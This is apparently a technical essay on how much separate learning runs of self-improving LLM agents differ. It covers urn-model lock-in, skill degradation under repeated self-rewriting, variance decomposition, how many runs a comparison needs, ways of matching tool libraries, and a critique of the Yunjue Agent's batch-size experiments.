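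Economists call this effect lock-in, and W. Brian Arthur used urn models in the 1980s to explain why one technology beats another. In one variant that Pemantle describes, the chance of adopting an option rises more than proportionally with its past use, for example with the square of that use. One option then takes over completely, and which one depends on early luck, so the worse of the two can win.

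Most agents choose a tool by matching its description to the task, so past use affects the choice indirectly. For example, Test-Time Tool Evolution drops rarely used tools when its library is full, so a tool that is used often early on is more likely to be kept. An agent may also copy an approach from its earlier work. In the Salesforce study, a strategy based on the Haversine distance formula spread this way.

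### What a test changes

Now suppose that the agent checks each result and records only successful uses. If reader A succeeds on 90% of pages and reader B on 60%, A's share approaches 100% in every run. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) generalizes this to successes that earn varying amounts of credit, provided that one option tends to earn more. A test that favours the better tool therefore makes the runs agree on that tool.

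This may take a very long time. If the success rates are p for the better tool and q for the worse one, Pemantle gives the chance of using the worse tool at task n as roughly proportional to

n^(−(p − q)/p)

With success rates of 90% and 60%, the exponent is −1/3, so the agent needs eight times as many tasks to halve its use of B. If B succeeded on 80% of pages, the exponent would be −1/9 and the agent would need 512 times as many. If the success rates are equal, the final share is random again. So a test can remove a bad tool fairly soon and still leave the choice between two decent ones to chance.

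Even with a test, the worse option can win if the scheme reacts too strongly to success. Pemantle reports a result by Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès for a scheme in which each success at step n moves a fraction C/(n + C) of the rival's share to the successful option. The urn with a test corresponds to C = 1. The worse option can win permanently whenever C is at least 1/p, where p is its success rate. For a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, that threshold is only 1.11. Noisy scores can separately let the worse tool win.

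Another way to remove the random outcome is to give some credit to the tool that the agent did not use. Even an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one ball of the other colour with each draw eventually becomes half red and half black in every run. But that, too, happens only in the very long term. After a million draws, about 97% of the imbalance from the first draw would remain on average. Real agents handle hundreds or thousands of tasks, so knowing that runs would eventually agree may have no practical value.

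### What pulls runs together

Some tasks leave little room for variation. Any two working tools that convert miles to kilometres give the same output for each input, whereas two working tools that summarise a web page can produce different summaries. Clear instructions probably also reduce variation. In Yagubyan's tests of agents with fixed tools, runs matched more closely on clearly specified tasks than on vague ones.

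Execution errors remove some of the remaining variety. If a tool crashes or returns nonsense, the agent repairs or discards it, which lowers a for that kind of difference. Running the tools does not reduce the difference between two readers that both pass the check, even if one drops tables. Merging can also make libraries more alike, for example by combining one run's four narrow readers into something like another run's single general one. However, the new code adds some variation.

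The model's own tendencies may be the strongest influence. Two runs normally use the same model, which tends to write similar things in response to similar requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, measured this for written skills. They split 87 skills written by human experts into 6,605 items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. Then they gave each model only a one-sentence topic, had it write ten skills, and counted how many of the ten contained each expert item.

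Of the items in the experts' content, 19% appeared in all ten of GPT-5.6-Luna's own skills, 42% in none and 39% in some. The pattern held in thirty more skills by the same model, which included items from the "all" group 95.1% of the time and items from the "none" group 1.1% of the time. The model was therefore highly predictable on about three-fifths of the experts' content, and most of the chance variation was in the rest. Different models also tended to omit the same items. An item missing from all ten of one model's skills was missing from all ten of another's 82% of the time, compared with an expected 48% if the omissions had been unrelated.

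### Thirty rounds of rewriting without feedback

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues tested what these habits do to a skill over time. Six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus, rewrote the experts' skills thirty times in a row. In each round, the researchers gave the model the latest version and one sentence about the skill's subject, and asked it to find faults and improve the skill. The model saw no tasks, results or judgements. The same model then worked as an agent with the rewritten skill, so it could benefit if the rewriting had made the text suit it better.

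The main benchmark was SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks ranging from natural science to office work. A program checks each result. Each task came with one skill. The models rewrote only the skill's written document, not its scripts or reference files, so the results are evidence about written skills and not about tools. Two other benchmarks consisted of 760 logic questions and 1,100 medical calculations, which the model answered with the skill in its prompt.

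| Average success rate | Expert's skill | After 30 rounds | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | not tested |
| Logic questions | 86.2% | 71.4% | about 71% |
| Medical calculations | 89.7% | 78.7% | 81.1% |

On SkillsBench, the average loss was 7.1 percentage points after one round, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. By then, every agent did worse than with the expert's skill, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. On the other two benchmarks, thirty rounds of attempted improvement left the skills about as useful as no skill, or slightly worse.

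Most of these figures come from one attempt at each of only 87 tasks, so chance could affect them noticeably. But for GPT-5.6-Luna, the researchers repeated the whole SkillsBench evaluation sixteen times. The success rate averaged 39.9% with the original skills and 26.7% with the rewritten ones, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 4.6 points. The rewritten skills did worse in all sixteen evaluations, so chance is very unlikely to explain the decline.

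The rewritten texts moved towards what each model would have written unaided, which the researchers call the model's prior. They compared the distinctive words in each skill with those in ten skills the model wrote unaided. A distance of 1 means that a text is as close to the unaided skills as those are to one another. The average distance fell from 1.37 to 1.19 in five rounds and was 1.22 after thirty, so the rewritten skills settled between the expert's version and the model's own.

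The models mainly lost information they would not have written unaided. Across the three benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten unaided skills survived thirty rounds, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. Items outside the prior also rarely returned once lost: of those lost in the first SkillsBench rewrite, only 6% were back after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items. An early loss can therefore affect every later version, because the model has no other source for the information.

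To test whether these losses caused the decline, the researchers put lost items back into the final SkillsBench skills. Restoring the items outside the prior raised the success rate from 25.7% to 34.5%, while restoring the other lost items raised it to 30.1%. This comparison is not quite fair because the models had lost more items outside the prior (roughly 2,500 versus 1,600 for GPT-5.6-Luna). A second test avoided this problem by deleting equal amounts of text from the original skills. Deleting items outside the prior lowered the success rate by 4.6 points on average across two models, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6. Each version had only one attempt per task, but in both tests the items outside the prior had the larger effect.

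Guo and colleagues also checked whether the outcome depended on luck. Five of the models rewrote every logic and medical skill in two more independent chains of thirty rounds. The final distances from the prior differed by 0.02 between a model's chains, although rewriting had moved the skills by about 0.12. The share of items outside the prior that survived differed by 3 points on average. Separate chains therefore moved in the same direction by nearly the same amount, but they may not have produced equivalent skills, since two texts can lose equally many items without losing the same ones.

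Runs can therefore agree even when their tools are poor. In the urn with a test, the runs agree because the better tool keeps receiving more credit. Here nothing tested the skills, and the chains moved together because the same model has the same tendencies each time. In the recursion, *a* can be below 1 while every run approaches a library worse than the one it started with.

The chains agreed less in a smaller experiment, in which models rewrote customer service rules for an airline and a shop. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6% after thirty rounds, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. Across ten chains, GPT-5.6-Luna kept anywhere from 9% to 51% of the items outside the prior. Some of that range is expected, because the experiment used only two documents and few items.

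Code might survive rewriting better than prose, because running a tool would expose some of the damage, but the study did not test this. A simple alternative to rewriting was to leave the expert's text unchanged and mark the items outside the model's prior as deserving attention. This raised the SkillsBench success rate by 4.8 points on average, though the smallest gain, 1.1 points, amounts to a single task.

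### Agents that stop exploring

Feedback prevents some of these losses, but it can cause a different problem. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a separate team from the one behind the Yunjue Agent) describes "exploration collapse", in which agents improve early and then repeat whatever worked. In its main example, Reflexion, the artifacts are again written notes. The agent writes a short reflection after each attempt and reads its reflections before the next one.

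In one test, agents made twenty attempts at a maze of 25 rooms, with ten steps per attempt. Reflexion found a route to a reward of 40 points and kept taking it. It never found the room worth 80, which an agent with no memory occasionally reached by wandering. Reflexion still had the higher average. In most comparisons on three text adventure games, Reflexion also had a better average than the agent without memory but a lower best score.

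As with the urn, an early success makes the same choice more likely next time. Separate runs could settle into different routines if luck decides which reward an agent finds first, or into the same mediocre one if one route is much easier to find than the others. The paper does not report repeated learning runs, so its experiments can't distinguish these cases. Its standard deviations seem to cover only the last five attempts within a run. In the game Pentari, for example, Reflexion averaged 10 points with a standard deviation of zero, which suggests a fixed routine within that run but doesn't show whether a second run would do the same.

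The proposed remedy, APEX, keeps a map of milestones with the number of visits and average reward for each. A model regularly searches past attempts for options the agent noticed but never tried, and adds them to the map. The agent visits untried milestones first, then tends to favour those with high or uncertain rewards. In Pentari, APEX averaged 46 points over its last five attempts, but 24 when the researchers switched off the search for untried options. One such option was opening a chest the agent had already come across. Trying alternatives might also bring separate runs closer together, as crediting the unused colour does in an urn, but this has not been tested.

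### Early choices and fresh starts

A long conversation can carry a chance difference forward even before the agent saves anything. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this could happen in agents that write machine-learning programs. The model rereads the retained conversation before each step, so its early steps influence all the later ones. Two agents with the same instructions might start by opening different files or trying different types of model, and then spend the rest of their runs refining different approaches. The paper offers this as an explanation rather than a finding, and illustrates it with a diagram that the caption calls "schematic, not measured".

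*SkillVine* (2026) raises a similar concern about skill libraries that develop along a single path. Once a bad rule gets into such a library, the agent can't go back to the version without it and try something else.

AgentGA restarts its agents often. It runs three lines of agents side by side for up to twenty rounds and asks each agent for only three new experiments. The next agent in a line starts a new conversation but usually receives a copy of an earlier agent's code and notes. Its program replaces the line's current best only if it scores higher. Agents therefore inherit mostly executable code, but this code is a solution to one problem, not a library of tools for many.

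Tan and colleagues compared three arrangements on 16 data-science competitions and measured the share of human teams that each one beat. On average, a single agent in one long conversation beat 61.2% of teams, repeated fresh starts with nothing inherited beat 65.8%, and fresh starts with inherited work beat 71.1%. The upward trend is statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of fresh start is not. The gap between the long conversation and the fresh starts can't be attributed to path dependence, because most of the single agents stopped long before reaching their limit of 180 experiments.

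The full system's runs also give some evidence against a strong effect of early luck. In 8 of the 14 runs that lasted at least ten rounds, the line that finished best was not leading halfway through. However, these lines are not independent learning runs, because an agent can combine work from two of them. The full system also ran only once on each competition.

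## How to measure the spread between learning runs

To measure how much learning runs differ, a researcher has to repeat the learning several times and compare the resulting agents. The comparison can cover how many tasks each agent solves, how it approaches them, and which tools its library contains.

### Separating the library from luck in the test

Suppose two learning runs end with libraries that score 52% and 58% on the same test. The second library may be better, or the agent may just have been luckier on the day of the test. The law of total variance separates the two. If Y is the score and L is the library, then

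Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | L)] + Var(E[Y | L])

The first term is the variance among repeated executions with the same library, averaged over libraries. The second is the variance among the libraries' true mean scores, where a library's true mean is its average score over infinitely many executions.

Estimating both terms requires a nested design. The researcher completes several learning runs, freezes the final library from each, and executes each library several times on tasks that the agent did not learn from. Alternating between libraries also helps, because if the researcher finishes all the executions of one library before starting the next, a website change in between could look like a difference between libraries.

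Take five libraries with four executions each, and mean scores of 52, 55, 49, 58 and 51. The overall mean is 53, and the squared deviations from it are 1, 4, 16, 25 and 4. They add up to 50, so the variance of the five means is 50/4 = 12.5. Some of this is execution noise, because a mean of only four executions is still partly luck. If the variance among executions with one library is 4, a mean of four has a variance of 4/4 = 1. The estimate for the libraries themselves is therefore

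12.5 − 1 = 11.5

That is a standard deviation of 3.4 points between libraries, compared with 2 points between executions. A single learning run tested once has a variance of 11.5 + 4 = 15.5, of which the libraries account for 74%. (This share is the intraclass correlation again, with libraries in place of tasks.)

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns against leaving out the subtraction in a similar analysis of models' answers. Leaving it out causes the same bias that inflates the intraclass correlation when there are few repeats. One execution per library is not enough to calculate how much to subtract.

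The result can also be negative. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used the nested design for 1,030 learning runs and reports zero for the 9 of its 117 combinations of method, model and benchmark where this happened. A zero shows only that the learning runs' means differed no more than execution noise would explain, so the runs may still have differed in quality.

L has to include everything the agent carries from one task to the next. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of 100 tasks in fields such as law and finance, with feedback after each task. The agents could write skills, which here are documents of instructions. Across two models and three fields, agents that started afresh on every task averaged 0.469 out of 1. Agents that kept only their earlier context and feedback averaged 0.585, and those that also kept a skill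 library averaged 0.582. A test that froze the skills of an agent with both and discarded its context could therefore miss most of what the agent had gained.

### How many learning runs a comparison needs

Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods that change an agent's prompt, written skills, memories or harness. None of them mainly builds tool libraries. The standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points between executions and from 0 to 12.3 between learning runs.

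Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness's code, had the largest spread between learning runs. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, it averaged 22.6% on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. The standard deviation was 12.3 points between learning runs and 2.2 between executions, so a single learning run would have been very weak evidence of how well the method works. Trace2Skill, which writes a skill document, showed the opposite pattern on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For all three models tested, the estimated spread was zero between learning runs and 2.9 to 4.1 points between executions.

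These two numbers determine how many learning runs it takes to tell two methods apart. If each final artifact gets M executions, the number of learning runs per method is about

N = 15.7 × (between-run variance + execution variance / M) / D²

where D is the true difference between the methods. The constant 15.7 corresponds to a test at the usual 5% significance level that detects the difference 80% of the time. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the new method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. The table shows how many learning runs each method would need to establish a lead of that size.

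| Benchmark | One execution per learning run | Many executions per learning run |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 |

Repeating the test reduces the number of learning runs needed most on Terminal-Bench, where most of the noise comes from execution. It would help much less in the five-library example, which would require 22 learning runs per method with one execution per library, 17 with four, and at least 16 however many executions are run. The formula can give an answer of 1 because it treats the variances as known, but estimating the spread between learning runs requires at least two runs.

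### What three runs can show

Many studies stop at three learning runs. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, the Salesforce study of agents with written memories, used three for each setting. A standard deviation from three values is a very rough estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

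s × √((n − 1)/b) to s × √((n − 1)/a)

where s is the estimate from n runs, and a and b are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, a is 0.051 and b is 7.38.

| Learning runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Expected gap between best and worst, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 | 2.5 |
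| 8 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 3.5 |

If three runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to nearly 13. The estimate from the five libraries in the example is not much more precise, at 3.4 points with an interval from about 1.9 to 10.

The last column matters because papers often report the gap between the best and the worst run. This gap grows with the number of runs even if the agent is just as predictable, since every extra run is another chance of an unusually high or low score. With a true standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gap is 3.4 points for three runs and 5.1 for six. A reader can't compare the gaps in two papers without knowing how many runs each paper used.

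It is even harder to show that one method is less predictable than another. Suppose two methods have the same true spread and each gets three learning runs. The second method's standard deviation will still be at least 50% larger than the first's in 31% of such comparisons. One standard deviation would have to be more than six times the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

*MedSkill-E²* (2026), which improves written skills for medical agents, repeated its whole procedure three times from the same starting skills. Its method solved 8, 10 and 10 more test tasks than a simple rewrite of the skills, which is decent evidence of a higher average. The paper also reports that the method's scores varied less between runs, but with only three runs this could easily be chance.

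The intervals in the table can be misleading if the scores are far from normally distributed. Zeng and colleagues found that the scores of many methods fell into separate clusters because some learning runs produced clearly better artifacts than others. If four runs end near 60% and a fifth ends at 30%, the standard deviation is about 13 points, but four runs are about 6 points from the mean of 54 and the fifth is 24 points from it, so seeing all five scores is more useful.

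### Comparing what agents do

To find out whether two libraries with the same average score solve the same tasks, a researcher can compare how often two executions get different results on the same task when both use the same library and when each uses a different one.

Suppose library A solves a certain task in 90% of executions and library B solves it in 30%. Two executions with A differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, and two with B differ in 42%, for an average of 30%. One execution with A and one with B differ in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases. The libraries have therefore added 36 points of disagreement, which is the square of the difference between their success rates:

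(0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36

The added disagreement always equals this square, so its average over all tasks is zero only if the libraries have the same success rate on every task. Differences on separate tasks can't cancel out, as they can in a total score. With few executions, though, squaring the difference between observed success rates can overstate the added disagreement because of chance, so it's safer to count disagreements between pairs of executions.

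This comparison also requires frozen libraries, because in an ordinary learning run the agent usually attempts each task once, with whatever it has learned by then. Ye and colleagues note that task-level measures such as pass^3 don't directly apply to repeated learning runs.

Rerunning the agent without the library is a useful control when a study lists the tasks that a library has "unlocked". *SEAR* (2026), a study of robot agents that build up a library, looked at 276 combinations of model and task on which the agent had scored zero twice without the library. With the library, the agent scored above zero in 32.5% of attempts. On a third attempt without it, the agent scored above zero 22.5% of the time, so the library accounts for about 10 percentage points.

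The researcher can also compare the order in which agents call their tools, as Yagubyan did for agents with fixed tools. In separately learned libraries, however, equivalent tools may have different names, such as `read_pdf` and `extract_pdf_text`, so identical procedures can look different. The researcher first has to compare the libraries to decide which tools correspond.

### Comparing the libraries

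The number of tools is easy to report, but it is a weak measure of agreement between runs and hard to compare between systems. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on websites that change, found that libraries averaged 18.0 items with the method SkillWeaver and 6.0 with WALT. Both store executable code, but WALT checks its tools more strictly before keeping them. A third method, AWM, averaged 14.4 items, but those were written workflows rather than code.

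For two runs of the same system, a common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together. It is 0 if the libraries have nothing in common and 1 if they match completely. Here are two small libraries from imaginary runs:

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Same name? | Same output on shared inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page_text` | `fetch_page_text` | Yes | No, run 2's version drops tables |
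| `read_pdf` | `extract_pdf_text` | No | Yes |
| `convert_units` | `convert_units` | Yes | Yes |
| `solve_equation` | `equation_solver` | No | Yes |

The libraries share two tools when matched by name. There are 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 different names, so the Jaccard index is 2/6, or 0.33. They share three tools when matched by behaviour, out of 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 different tools, so the index is 3/5, or 0.60. A model that read only short descriptions might match all four pairs, which would give an index of 1. Matching by name also pairs the two page readers, although they are the only pair that behaves differently.

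Matching tools by name takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it misses synonyms and can match different tools that share a name. Comparing descriptions as vectors, or embeddings, as Test-Time Tool Evolution does when it searches its library, finds many synonyms, but the result depends on the threshold. Tool A can also match B, and B match C, while A is too far from C to match, so the researcher needs a further rule to form clusters.

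A model that compares tools can consider what they are for, but it may be strongly biased. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested models on whether programs in different languages did the same thing. In the C++ part of the test, Mistral-7B accepted nearly every pair as equivalent, while CodeLlama-13B rejected too many equivalent pairs. If Mistral-7B compared tool libraries, it would find almost perfect agreement between any two runs.

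ContinualSkillBench shows how much the rule can matter on real data. To check that its task sequences gave agents a chance to reuse skills, Guan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B list the core skills that each of the 500 tasks requires. They then measured how often a task needed a skill that an earlier task in the same field had needed. These lists describe tasks rather than libraries from learning runs, but the matching problem is the same.

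| Matching rule | Tasks with at least one earlier skill | Average share of a task's skills seen earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 59.6% | 26.7% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 63.8% | 29.4% |
| At least 0.85 | 69.5% | 35.5% |
| At least 0.80 | 79.4% | 44.5% |

The average share is two-thirds higher under the loosest rule than under the strictest, although the skills are the same. A study of learning runs could therefore report low or fairly high agreement depending on a threshold that most readers would skip over.

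Guan and colleagues also had a second model, Gemma-3-12B, score all 240,065 pairs of skills within the same field for functional equivalence. They gave it the skills' names and descriptions but no embedding scores. With a cut-off of 0.90, it found 876 equivalent pairs, compared with 249 for embeddings at 0.85. The Jaccard index between the two sets was only 0.180, so they shared about 172 pairs. The model therefore found about two-thirds of the embedding matches and some 700 other pairs.

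In one disagreement, the skills `cross_document_reconciliation` and `multi_document_evidence_synthesis` had an embedding similarity of 0.589, but the judge gave them 0.95. In another, `json_file_reading` and `jsonl_file_reading` had a similarity of 0.930, but the judge gave them 0.30. The judge's low score for the second pair seems reasonable, because a JSON file holds one structure and a JSONL file holds a separate one on each line, so a simple reader for one will often fail on the other. The high score for the first pair is less clearly right, because reconciling documents means finding where they conflict, which an agent can skip when it combines evidence. People checked the lists of skills in this study, but Guan and colleagues report no such check of the equivalence scores, so it's hard to say which rule was right more often.

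Under both rules, though, related skills were closer together in the chosen order of tasks than in random orders. With the judge's matches, 25.7% of a task's skills had appeared in the previous five tasks, compared with 20.4% in random orders. A comparison can thus be more reliable than the percentages in it, as long as the researcher applies the same rule to both sides.

### Running the tools on shared inputs

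Because tools are code, researchers can also compare them by running them. As *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) explains, no general procedure can decide whether any two programs give the same output for every possible input, so researchers run the programs on a limited set of inputs and group the programs whose outputs match on all of them.

Whether two tools match then depends on the inputs used to compare them. The two page readers from the example would look equivalent on any set of pages without tables. *HyClone* (2025), a method for finding programs that do the same job, reduces this problem by generating inputs for each program separately and running both programs on both sets. Its score is the share of outputs that match, but it discards inputs that crash the program they were written for. For tool libraries it would be better to keep these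 inputs, since a tool that crashes on scanned PDF files is different from one that can read them.

Tools also need more preparation than short test programs. If they fetch web pages, the researcher should use recorded pages so that both tools receive the same content. If one tool takes an address and the other takes an address and a format, the researcher has to write a small adapter. Requiring identical output may be too strict, because an extra blank line rarely matters to the model that reads it.

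Running the code can also check a model's judgement of which programs are equivalent. *Functional Entropy* (2026) had a model group equivalent programs, then executed the programs in each group to see whether their results matched. This catches false matches but misses equivalent programs that the model put into different groups, so a study that relies on a model's judgement should also run a sample of the pairs that the model judged to be different.

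Even with a good matching rule, the Jaccard index can understate how similar two libraries are, because it pairs tools one to one. If one run has a general page reader and another has four narrow ones, at most one of the four can match, although together they may handle the same pages. A researcher can instead test both libraries on a common set of inputs, measuring what share each can handle and noting which inputs only one of them handles.

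With several learning runs, the researcher compares every pair of libraries and averages the results. Five runs give ten pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each library appears in four of them. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026), which learns movement programs for robots, reports 12 pairwise comparisons on a shared set of 1,024 movement fragments. These come from four groups of three runs, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons. The three runs in each group also learned from different recordings, which is a harder test than repeating the learning on the same tasks.

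### Why reuse within one run is not agreement

Papers on tool-building agents more often report how much an agent reuses its tools. Lu and colleagues define the tool reuse rate as

TRR@k = number of tools reused at least k times / number of tools in the library

Suppose an agent has reused the ten tools in its library 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 30 times. Then TRR@1, the share of tools reused at least once, is 0.9, TRR@5 is 0.4 and TRR@10 is 0.2. Lu and colleagues report that Test-Time Tool Evolution, which writes executable tools, had a TRR@1 of 0.99 and a TRR@10 of 0.41 on their own benchmark, SciEvo. It scored 0.48 and 0.05 on SciEval, another set of science questions.

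A high rate suggests that the agent is writing useful, general tools, but the rate can also rise when nothing has improved. Deleting the unused tool in the example would raise TRR@1 to 1, and a longer series of tasks gives each tool more chances to reach k. It also isn't always clear what counts as reuse. In the published procedure, the usage counter that guides pruning starts at 1 for a new tool and goes up whenever the system drops a duplicate of it. If TRR used that counter, every tool would pass at k = 1, so the reported 0.48 must come from a different count.

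A reuse rate can't show whether runs agree, because it doesn't depend on which tools the agent reuses. A second run could build ten completely different tools with the same ten reuse counts. Its TRR would be identical at every k, even though the two libraries had no tools in common. The same limitation applies to two measures of saturation, the number of new tools per task and evolutionary generality loss (the ratio of new tools to tool calls, used for the Yunjue Agent).

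### What a study should report

Most papers don't give enough information to estimate the spread. In their survey of nine papers, Zeng and colleagues looked at 178 results and found none with an error bar. Only six were averages over several learning runs, and for 152 the paper did not state how many runs there had been. At a minimum, a study of an agent that builds its own tools should give:

- The number of learning runs, including any that crashed or that the researchers left out, and the number of executions of each final library.
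- The score of every learning run, with separate standard deviations for learning runs and executions.
- The order of the tasks, and whether it was the same in every run. Ye and colleagues recommend testing several random orders. Repeating each order more than once makes it possible to separate the effect of the order from other chance differences.
- The evolution batch size.
- The exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and any seeds. A name like "GPT-5" is not enough if the provider updates the model behind it.
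- The starting library, the version of the harness, and the thresholds for reusing, merging and deleting tools.
- Which websites and other services were live, and how the researchers graded the answers.
- The rule for deciding that two tools are equivalent, with its threshold or test inputs.
- The final library from every learning run, so that other researchers can try a different rule.

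## Batch size and tool overlap in the Yunjue Agent

Few developers of tool-building agents mention run-to-run variance as plainly as Li and colleagues do in their January 2026 report on the Yunjue Agent, whose tools are executable Python code. They acknowledge that "toolsets can exhibit variance across experimental runs" because models generate text partly by chance. They call consistent convergence of the tool library vital for reliability but leave the problem to future work. They also argue that the agent converges on much the same capabilities whatever its batch size or starting library. These two positions are hard to reconcile, and the experiments can't show which is right because Li and colleagues report no repeated learning runs for any setting.

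### Six roles and a merge after every batch

The system divides its work among six roles, each with its own prompt. Four of them deal with a single question:

- The Manager reads the question and the list of stored tools, picks the tools that the question needs, and specifies any that are missing.
- The Tool Developer turns each specification into Python code.
- The Executor works on the question by calling the tools. If it finds partway through that it needs a PDF reader, for example, it pauses and requests one from the Manager.
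- The Integrator extracts the final answer from the Executor's report and puts it into the required format.

The Aggregator and the Merger maintain the library. In the main experiments, Gemini 3 Pro fills every role except the Tool Developer, which uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The evolution batch size is 16.

A tool made for one question does not reach the others until the batch ends, so the agent may write several page readers at once. The Aggregator then sorts every tool, old and new, into groups of duplicates, and the Merger writes one replacement for each group. In symbols,

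T(t) = Φ(T(t−1) ∪ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ P_B)

T(t) is the library after batch t, P₁ to P_B are the new tools from the batch's B questions, and Φ stands for grouping and merging.

The Aggregator receives the tools' names, descriptions and inputs, but not their code. It is prompted to group two tools only if a single function could do both jobs without switching between different methods. It should therefore group `search_web` with `web_query_tool`, but keep a spreadsheet reader apart from a PDF reader. It can't detect that one page reader drops tables and another preserves them unless this is in their descriptions.

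The Merger does receive the code, with instructions to preserve everything the original tools could do and to hard-code minor settings, such as how long to wait for a website. Two runs could therefore end with page readers that have the same name, description and inputs but different time limits for loading a website.

Other instructions make runs more alike. The Manager may request a new tool only when the stored ones can't do the job, even in combination. Tool names must consist of a verb and a target, with no reference to the topic. For any question that needs the internet, the Manager must select one tool to search the web and another to retrieve the text of a page.

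The Manager's prompt includes the names `web_search`, `fetch_url_text` and `eval_math_expression` as examples, so nearly every run should end up with tools like these. Li and colleagues describe the most frequently used tools, including `web_search`, `fetch_text_url` and `evaluate_expression_math`, as having emerged spontaneously, but finding them in two libraries is weak evidence that the agent discovers the same tools by itself. The developers also supply a tool for reading images, so the library isn't quite empty at the start.

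### Whether merging averages out chance

Li and colleagues compare merging tools to mini-batch averaging, a standard technique for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network in small steps, and each step follows a gradient, an estimate of the direction that would reduce the network's errors. An estimate from one example is noisy. Averaging the estimates from a mini-batch of B independent examples divides the variance by B, so with 16 examples the standard deviation falls to a quarter of its value for one example. By analogy, merging similar tools from many questions should make the library depend less on chance.

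The analogy is loose because programs can't be averaged. If three page readers drop tables and one preserves them, the merged tool will either drop tables or preserve them. A larger batch gives the Merger more examples to work from, but the code it generates still varies by chance.

The second comparison is with best-of-N selection, which produces N candidates and keeps the best. Suppose a newly written page reader has a 30% chance of preserving tables. With one candidate, 30% of runs would get such a reader. With five, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so most runs would agree if the Merger always kept a reader that preserves tables.

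That condition is hard to meet because the Yunjue Agent learns without correct answers. It can detect when a tool crashes, but a tool that drops a table causes no error. The Merger's prompt also requires it to preserve every function, which is a different task from choosing the best version. Selection can help only when several questions in one batch need the same tool, because a specialised tool that only one question needs has a single candidate at any batch size.

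Li and colleagues note that a batch of similar questions gives the Merger more versions of the same tool to choose from, while a batch of varied questions covers more needs. They suggest using small batches early in a run and larger ones later. If merging reduces the effect of chance as mini-batches do in model training, the opposite schedule might be better, since the agent writes its most widely used tools early. They have not tested either schedule.

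### Four batch sizes on 200 questions

To study batch size, Li and colleagues gave the agent 200 questions, half from HLE and half from DeepSearchQA, whose questions require extensive web research. They tested four batch sizes, and the agent, which used GPT-5, started each one with no accumulated tools. The last column of the table shows a baseline in which GPT-5 had only a Python interpreter and kept no tools.

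| | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | No stored tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 40.0% |
| Calls that succeeded | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 81.8% |
| Tokens per call | 110 | 130 | 188 | 108 | 518 |

The best batch size beat the worst by 4.0 percentage points, or eight questions. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), about 3.5 points, so these scores can't show which batch size would do best on new questions.

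Even for these particular 200 questions, the ranking could easily be luck. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, two runs of the same agent with fixed tools gave different results on about 18% to 30% of GAIA tasks. If the Yunjue Agent is about as consistent, its score on 200 questions would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 to 2.7 points. The best and worst scores from four equally good settings would then differ by 4.4 to 5.6 points on average, slightly more than the gap in the table. Batch size might still change the score by two or three points, but this experiment could not detect an effect that small.

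The libraries differed more visibly. With a batch size of 8, the agent created the most tools, made the most tool calls and used the most tokens per call. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's randomness, which is plausible because the number of tools did not rise or fall steadily with batch size. If batch size were the cause, there would have to be some reason why 8 produced more tools than both 4 and 16.

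But with no repeats, nobody can separate batch size from chance. Let the number of tools at batch size B be

y(B) = m + b(B) + e(B)

where m is the overall average, b(B) is the effect of the batch size and e(B) is chance. One observation at each size gives only the sum b(B) + e(B). The peak at 8 could be all batch effect, all chance or a mixture. Li and colleagues cite this experiment as their evidence that toolsets vary between runs, but it would support that conclusion properly only if the batch size had stayed the same.

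Fixing this would take three learning runs at each of two batch sizes. That is 1,200 attempts at questions, fewer than half as many as in the agent's single pass through HLE.

Li and colleagues also conclude from this experiment that the system "invariably converges to a consistent equilibrium of capabilities" because the final libraries were similar in size. Similar size is weak evidence of similar capabilities. Matching tools across the four final libraries, or running them on the same inputs, would have tested the claim more directly.

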